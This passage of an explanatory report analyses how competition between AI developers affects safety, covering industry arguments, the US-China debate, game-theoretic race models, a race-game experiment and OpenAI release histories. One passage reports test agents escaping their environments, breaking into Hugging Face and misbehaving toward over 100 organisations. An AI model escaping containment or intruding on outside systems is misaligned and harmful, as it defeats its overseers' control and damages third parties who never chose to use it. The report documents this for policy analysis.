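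The selection argument explains speed better than it explains how Altman treated the board. A chief executive can move fast and still tell the directors everything. Altman also co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so competition between frontier developers did not put him there, even if it helped bring him back.

Caution may also attract money and staff. Skeet suggests that some investors might want to back a company that moves slowly. Understanding AI reports a widely held belief that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took too few precautions. Their company now leads the main indexes, but it has also kept releasing frontier models. Its success shows that investors will pay for a reputation for safety in a company that keeps up with its competitors. It is much less certain that they would stay with one that had fallen a year behind.

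## The view that competition and speed can serve safety

Some people who accept that AI companies are racing think the race can also make AI safer. Anthropic's leaders say companies can compete on safety. OpenAI says releasing models often, in small steps, exposes faults while they can do only limited damage. Many developers and US officials add that if a careful company or country stops, it will leave the frontier to a less careful one.

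### Competing to be careful

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic builds a technology that its chief executive considers dangerous. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can publish safety techniques for others to use, attract good researchers with its responsible practices and tell the public about the risks in detail. If rivals copy it, the whole industry becomes safer than it would have been without that company. This is the "race to the top", which Amodei says does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

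Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for researchers could plausibly spread safety practices, because good researchers are scarce. A company that loses several of them because it lacks a rival's safety practice has a commercial motive to copy it, even if its leaders care little about safety. But candidates can only reward what they can see from outside, such as a published policy or a well-known research team, and are unlikely to know how long testers had with the last model. Companies also have little reason to copy a practice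 that costs more than the lost recruits were worth.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but being in the lead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top on safety, and is drawing other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world gets too little in exchange for the extra speed. He also points out that a company can run the race to the top from second place, as Amodei concedes.

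That last point is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. Even if a frontier company can raise its rivals' standards, Anthropic still has to show that the influence it gains from being first rather than second outweighs the added haste caused by racing for first place. Amodei's recruitment story doesn't show this, because candidates could praise a company in second place just as easily.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Regulation can change what the market rewards, whichever company is ahead.

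### Which practices have spread

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic developed it with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR published a broader proposal later that month.

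At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had signed but not yet published: the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), as well as Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

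The practice went from one company to twelve in a little over two years, which fits Amodei's account. But most of these companies made their promise at a summit of governments, so official pressure may explain the spread as well as recruitment does. OpenAI also claims some of the credit, saying in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the Seoul commitments. If companies want credit for a safety practice, they must think a reputation for safety is worth something, which gives some support to the idea of a race to the top.

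It is harder to tell how much the frameworks improved safety. A developer gives up much less by publishing a document than by delaying a model. Rivals can also follow a leader that loosens its rules. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its policy several times since 2023.

Embedded evaluators may provide a better test of Amodei's mechanism than the frameworks do. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting them, whether or not other companies did the same. Anthropic had begun working with them by late November. They are more burdensome and intrusive than a published policy, so if rivals accept them before any law requires it, that will be stronger evidence for the mechanism.

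Support for slowing down has spread faster than actual delays. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay. But a few days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result. Anthropic has since announced a six-week delay to a training run.

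### Releasing models in small steps

OpenAI makes a different argument, for what it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of this argument, proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each one. This would give the public time to understand AI and governments time to regulate it while the stakes were still relatively low. Developers would also face fewer situations in which they had only one chance to get things right.

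The argument depends on whether AI develops gradually. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Under that assumption, it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution as practice for AGI, and OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The company now sees AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

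Suppose a company releases four models in a year, each slightly better than the last. Fraudsters find a way to misuse the second, and the company fixes the problem before releasing the third. If it had saved all its improvements for a single launch, the fraudsters would have discovered the same weakness in a much more capable model.

This is a good argument for small steps, but not for quick ones. A company could release a slightly better model every six months and still learn from each. It might learn more, because its staff would have longer to study what went wrong before they trained the next model. Competition can make releases more frequent, but it can also make the steps larger, since a company that has fallen behind wants to catch up with a single release.

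Iterative deployment also depends on people noticing the faults. They usually notice when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they may not notice when it gives useful help to a terrorist who tells nobody, or when a fault appears only in rare conditions. Other faults may not exist yet in the weaker models. OpenAI partly accepts this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

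The damage must also be reversible. A company cannot recall an open-weight model, make people forget dangerous information, or undo its rivals' response to a launch. OpenAI recognised this risk in its early statement, saying it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, for example because releases began "accelerating an unsafe race". By the time it published that statement, Google had already sped up its internal reviews in response to ChatGPT.

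Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Hadfield and later led policy research at OpenAI, objects to how the company has used the idea. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and argued that its new account favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that expects to discover faults by releasing models will often lack such evidence beforehand, and may treat that lack as permission to release.

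OpenAI can reply that it also tests models before release and may limit a risky one to trusted users or a secure setting, which makes iterative deployment compatible with caution. But the company still needs a separate rule for when not to release, because the argument for learning from use doesn't provide one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* sets an outer limit by opposing the release of any superintelligent system that its developer cannot reliably align and keep under control.

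### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often let their own staff use a model before releasing it to customers, and sometimes instead of releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed faults that tests had missed, and presents this as support for iterative deployment.

Using a model internally helps a company find faults, but it does much less to help society adjust, because people can't adapt to a model they don't know about. If a company keeps its best models for its own research, they can get further ahead of what the public has seen, which makes the next public release a larger step. Internal use also means that fewer people look for faults, and all of them work for the company that wants to use the model.

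AI's growing role in AI research makes this problem worse. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because companies were using models to help build the next generation. A model can therefore speed up the development of its successor even if it is never sold. In its early statement, OpenAI said the final stages of such a process would probably go quickly, which would leave little time to learn from each step.

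Keeping a model unreleased does not always protect people outside the company. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. These organisations hadn't chosen to use the agents and couldn't have prepared for them.

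### If the careful company stops

Companies are reluctant to slow down alone partly out of self-interest, but there is also a public-interest argument against doing so. If the most careful company stops, its customers and researchers will go elsewhere, and people who worry less about the risks will shape the most powerful models.

A company may be right that it is more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe this about itself. A chief executive who thinks the firm is slightly more careful can use the argument for staying ahead to justify almost any speed, because some rival will nearly always be worse. The argument is more persuasive from a company that has said in advance what it will do with a lead and what would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't check what a company's leaders believe.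 The argument is also weaker if the company's own launches make its rivals hurry, as the launch of ChatGPT seems to have done.

### The argument about China

The same argument applies to countries. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) warns that an authoritarian government with the best AI could use it for repression and military advantage. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies published any safety evaluation results. The US government's CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards. The figure for comparable American models was 8%.

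Anthropic expects that if Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to skip safety checks, and governments will be less willing to regulate. It wants the US to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. An American company with a longer lead would have more time for testing. Anthropic also thinks the US could negotiate better with China if it had that lead.

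Officials in Washington have mostly used this argument to oppose slowing down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, President Donald Trump said the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

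Vice President JD Vance took a similar position on 14 September. He said the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that the US had to stay ahead of China. He was also suspicious of AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He did not endorse a pause, according to Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

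Trump's position has since become more complicated, as he rejects global regulation of AI but has not ruled out an agreement with China. Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September, he said he wanted to leave the issue of superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By early November he was open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In speeches to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump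 says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

### How much time a lead can buy

The China argument is a weak objection to modest rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American safety bills mainly require large companies to disclose information, such as the document that sets out how their models should behave. A long slowdown could make the US lose its lead, but it is hard to see how disclosure could, since it only takes up some staff time.

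Suppose the US leads by eight months, roughly CAISI's estimate from April, and China keeps up its current pace whatever the US does. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in eight months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in sixteen months, by which time American models are eight months behind where they would have been at full speed. Either way, the US can delay its models by a total of eight months before it loses the lead.

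Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a delay of that length is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead is much shorter than that, the US would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, although Amodei doesn't say so and his September plan ended with global coordination.

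Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In September, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The current American lead is too short to provide that much time, but the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure would be about enough. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, tighter chip controls might provide useful time, but not enough.

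The eight-month limit also holds only if China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distilling American models. If so, they would slow down when American companies did, and the lead would last longer. But Parrack warns that China could make up most of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and thinks the US should use a slower pace to improve security.

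Parrack is more optimistic than Lifland about how much the US can do for safety without falling behind China, because the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If their AI systems were equally capable, a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. The US could then use part of its lead for safety and still match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computers. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including if export controls collapse or China decides to pool its computing power.

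An agreement would avoid the limit, but keeping a large lead can conflict with making a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Chinese experts Qi interviewed already saw American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain their country.

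Lifland would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then they would go as slowly as they could without losing.

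## What race models and experiments predict

How slowly a company can go without losing depends on what its rivals do. Economists and game theorists have tried to work this out with race models, simplified games in which each company chooses its speed or its level of safety. Researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can do better by changing only its own. The models make the informal argument about rivalry precise enough for researchers to see where it fails, and experimenters have begun to put real people in the same position.

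### Two teams and one prize

Much of the later work refers back to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

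A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). It should therefore undercut the leader when

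*s* − *d* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* > *d* / *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival, so it sets *s* to *d* / *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same rule.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. To draw level, the trailing team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.45, which would make winning worth 0.45. Letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × 0.6, which is also 0.45, so the trailing team gains nothing by catching up. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

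A longer lead increases safety in the same way as less hostility. If the gap doubles to 0.6 while enmity stays at 1, the leader's safety level also doubles. The leader takes risks only because someone is close behind, so the gap of a few points between the best American models matters.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also let the number of teams vary, and gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that ability matters more than skipping precautions. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1:

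| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger because they narrow the average gap between first and second place, which is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

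More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know the gap has to choose a level of precaution that suits the average case.

This apparent argument for secrecy depends on the teams choosing only once, so that no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same.

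### When two companies can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that respond to each other. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge improves at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

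The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number for the risk the companies run if they race from the edge of safety:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing can last and pacing cannot.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*) × *α*, either can last.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing can last, but the companies will not race in all circumstances.

The lower cutoff is each company's net loss when both slow down. Each loses some growth but suffers less damage from its rival. The upper cutoff is a company's loss when it slows down alone, which is higher because it loses the same growth with no reduction in the damage from its rival.

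With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example from the paper, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while against a rival that never does. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. The two companies could pace forever if each expected the other to slow down in return.

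In this middle range, a chief executive who says "we would slow down if they did" may be telling the truth, and so may a rival who says the same. Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rose to 0.8 and the hazard stayed at 0.9, the cutoffs would drop to 0.2 and 0.4, and slowing down would be the better choice even against a rival that kept racing.

Pacing is harder when companies can hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's internal progress stays secret for a fixed time, until it deploys the model. If two companies agree to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed for six months before the other finds out, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing at once. Pacing lasts under a moderate hazard only if the delay is short enough, but under a very high hazard it can last however long the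 delay is, because no company wants to be far ahead of what is safe.

One suggestion is that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before companies deploy them. The usual reason for having such evaluators is to find faults, but they would also let each company see that its rivals had kept their word.

Better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends before the technology passes a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on how much each company trusts that its rival is not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. In the moderate case, speeding up monitoring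 can at first make things worse, because a company that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has a reason to wait and stop second.

The models' results on openness therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing how close a rival is can tempt a company to hurry, but if the company can see that the rival has slowed down, it can slow down too without falling behind.

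### Dividing the industry among more companies

The number of competitors matters in another way if money and chips are limited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

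One race model has a critical number of companies. Below that number, a company can expect to gain from building AGI. Above it, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave the company that builds it worse off. Racing can still be rational, because a rival's AGI would bring the same danger without any of the profit. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also raises the risk depends on whether there are more or fewer companies than the critical number.

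Mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public developer can improve safety in some versions of the model. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival would have had much the same effect as a merger.

Competition can also make companies too slow to deploy AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when companies deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy too early, which is more likely when their systems are similar. But a company may also wait and let a rival discover the faults. Anthropic's early restraint with Claude is as consistent with this pattern as with a costly signal.

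### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the several reasons a company in a race may hurry. The model follows three companies through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate the engineering behind AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to develop more capable models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives early has better odds of winning it.

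Delay has a benefit in this model, because safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later system. Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. For racing companies this hurdle is about 8.3% a month, and it has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, the ordinary preference for getting money sooner.
- 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality. Each company ignores the losses that its own speed may cause the other two.
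- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a head start improves the odds of winning the prize.

If all three companies delayed together, a reduction of 8.3% would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. If a common rule set one pace for all three to maximise their joint value, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because one of them gets the prize in any case and hurrying gains them nothing as a group.

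| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not forecasts. The contest's 7.5 points are inferred, not measured. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, finds that the other two motives explain very little of this, and assigns the rest to the contest. If the companies were hurrying for another reason, such as a chief executive who liked to move fast, the calculation would still count that as competition.

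The contest's share of the danger also depends on the order in which Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If Gan first makes each company bear the full hazard of its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The average across the two orders is 65%. When the model starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average is 44%, so the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest.

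Some of the model's results are useful even if its exact numbers are wrong. A company that slows down alone still lowers the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than if all companies slowed down together. When one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The pauses of 2026 offer a first chance to compare these predictions with what real rivals do.

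Extra safety work also reduces risk less than one might expect, because it makes racing less dangerous and companies respond by racing harder. In the model, if every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so the model predicts that it may reduce the risk but will not slow the race.

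In the model, complete openness would slow the race, because no company could get ahead if every company published its findings immediately. They would all choose the pace that a common rule would set. Real open releases, however, come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals.

### What happens when testing shrinks

Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing in more detail. It ranks dangerous capabilities by severity and assumes that tests can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there. An AI system is therefore at least as dangerous as the worst capability testers find, and may be more so.

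If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold is

exp(−*k* × *x*)

where *x* is how far the model has gone past the threshold and *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. When both are 1, testers miss the crossing 37% of the time. If the company halves the sensitivity of its tests, they miss it 61% of the time. The model would have to go twice as far past the threshold before they had the same chance of catching it as before.

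Bova and his co-authors name competition as one of two main causes of weak testing, along with uncertainty about how fast capabilities will advance. Competition can prevent companies from building good tests or acting on the results. The formula describes only what happens after testing weakens. A company might also cut its testing budget because of bad management or overconfidence, so the formula cannot show how often competition is the reason.

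### What people did in a race game

Models assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Each participant ran an imaginary technology company against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and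 players who tied got 50 each.

Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

The results did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also did not support the prediction that people's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect their decisions.

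| Factor | Effect on Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 60% | None: about 56% of choices in both groups (Cohen's *d* = −0.03) |
| Maximum risk of 10% instead of 60% or 90% | More: 64% of choices (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32) |
| The player's taste for risk | None that the researchers could detect |
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | Odds about 1.8 times as high |
| Each step behind, after both players chose Safe | Odds about 1.3 times as high |

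Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

The game's rules may explain why the higher risk levels made so little difference. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback. One Unsafe choice was therefore worth the risk in every group, provided the rival did not respond by choosing Unsafe too.

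Players often seemed to respond to their rivals' moves. In the main analysis, the other player's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice, which fits the idea that one company's shortcut encourages the next. But the effect was less than half as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some players may therefore have behaved alike without influencing each other.

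The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in a similar one that left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). It also applied mainly to players who had just chosen Safe, and it disappeared or reversed among those who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers planned none of these comparisons in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

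The experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a competitor. Measuring this would have required a comparison group whose members each played the same game alone, for a prize that depended only on their own progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. People's actual choices were much noisier than these strategies. AI systems' choices may be less noisy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models and reported that they used more extreme strategies than people did.

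### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Three assumptions do most of the work in these results.

The simplest race models assume that one winner takes everything. This assumption matters a great deal in Gan's model, where the racing companies' chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter of their future value instead of half. Today's AI market is far from winner-take-all, since the lead changes hands and users can switch easily. AI products also have few network effects, in which each new user makes a product more useful to the others, according to an article in Lawfare.

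The market could still end up with one winner. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that races without a finish line tend to turn into monopolies, and that a developer with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Executives may also expect a much larger prize than current sales suggest.

The models also assume that safety work slows development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. That fits an extra month of testing on a finished model better than it fits work on reliability, which customers want anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, safety knowledge grows at a rate that companies cannot change. The model therefore leaves out companies' ability to fund safety research and share the results, which would make it easier for everyone to pace development.

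The assumption that a disaster harms every developer is the one that fits most unevenly. It is realistic for the worst cases, since an AI that escaped human control would very likely harm its maker's competitors too. It is wrong for most everyday failures, which cost the developer business and may help its rivals. The experiment is closer to these everyday failures, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

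The prospect of a shared disaster can also slow companies down, but only if it threatens the companies themselves and they believe the threat is real. Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how dangerous their technology is, whereas people at real companies disagree widely about the danger. A company whose leaders estimate that the hazard is below the lower cutoff will keep racing, even if its rivals are right to be afraid.

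## Whether rivals set OpenAI's release dates and testing time

OpenAI's releases test the effect of competition more directly than a race model does, because people who worked on them have described how the company chose some of the dates and how long testers had. At each release, a rival may have changed the date, OpenAI may have cut its testing, and harm may have followed. The best evidence for each of these comes from a different release, and no single release has good evidence for all three.

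### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival changing an OpenAI release date. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Altman then told staff to rush out a competing product. One remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks" (Reuters, reprinted by Inside Retail, June 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

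Before the rumours, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. If that was still the plan in November, news of Anthropic's project brought the launch forward by about four months. The two-week effort to launch ChatGPT built on existing work. Some employees were already working on what they called a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface.

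OpenAI was also hurrying to beat Anthropic, which was holding its chatbot, Claude, back, by its own account to do safety research. Altman may still have had good reason to fear a launch, since Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 and could have decided to release it at any time.

The Reuters account depends on anonymous people recalling events from more than three years earlier. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an article for the product's third anniversary that Briefly reposted, also says Altman's motive was to beat a competitor to market. It adds that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product.

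"Unfinished" could mean unsafe or merely unreliable, and neither account mentions a safety test that OpenAI skipped. OpenAI did not tell its board about the launch in advance, which was a failure of oversight but is weak evidence about testing. The best-documented effect on safety was at other companies, such as Google, which sped up its reviews.

### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI was therefore already testing GPT-4 when it hurried ChatGPT out. It had the same chief executive and the same rivals in both cases, so neither can fully explain why it treated the two releases so differently.

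GPT-4 also came out in March, the month OpenAI officials had discussed before they heard about Anthropic's chatbot, which suggests that rivals did not set its release date. This evidence is modest, because Reuters reports only that officials "considered" March for the assistant, and nobody has published the schedule for GPT-4 itself.

OpenAI could probably wait to release GPT-4 because ChatGPT was already drawing millions of users, and a company with a popular product loses less by delaying the next one. This fits the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes more precautions when its rivals are further behind. GPT-4 therefore shows that OpenAI could spend half a year on testing in a competitive industry, but not that it would do so with rivals close behind. Even after the long test period, directors objected to how the company had reviewed some GPT-4 features.

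### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. A company may choose such a date to draw attention away from a rival without rushing the work, so the date is evidence of haste only if OpenAI had planned to launch later.

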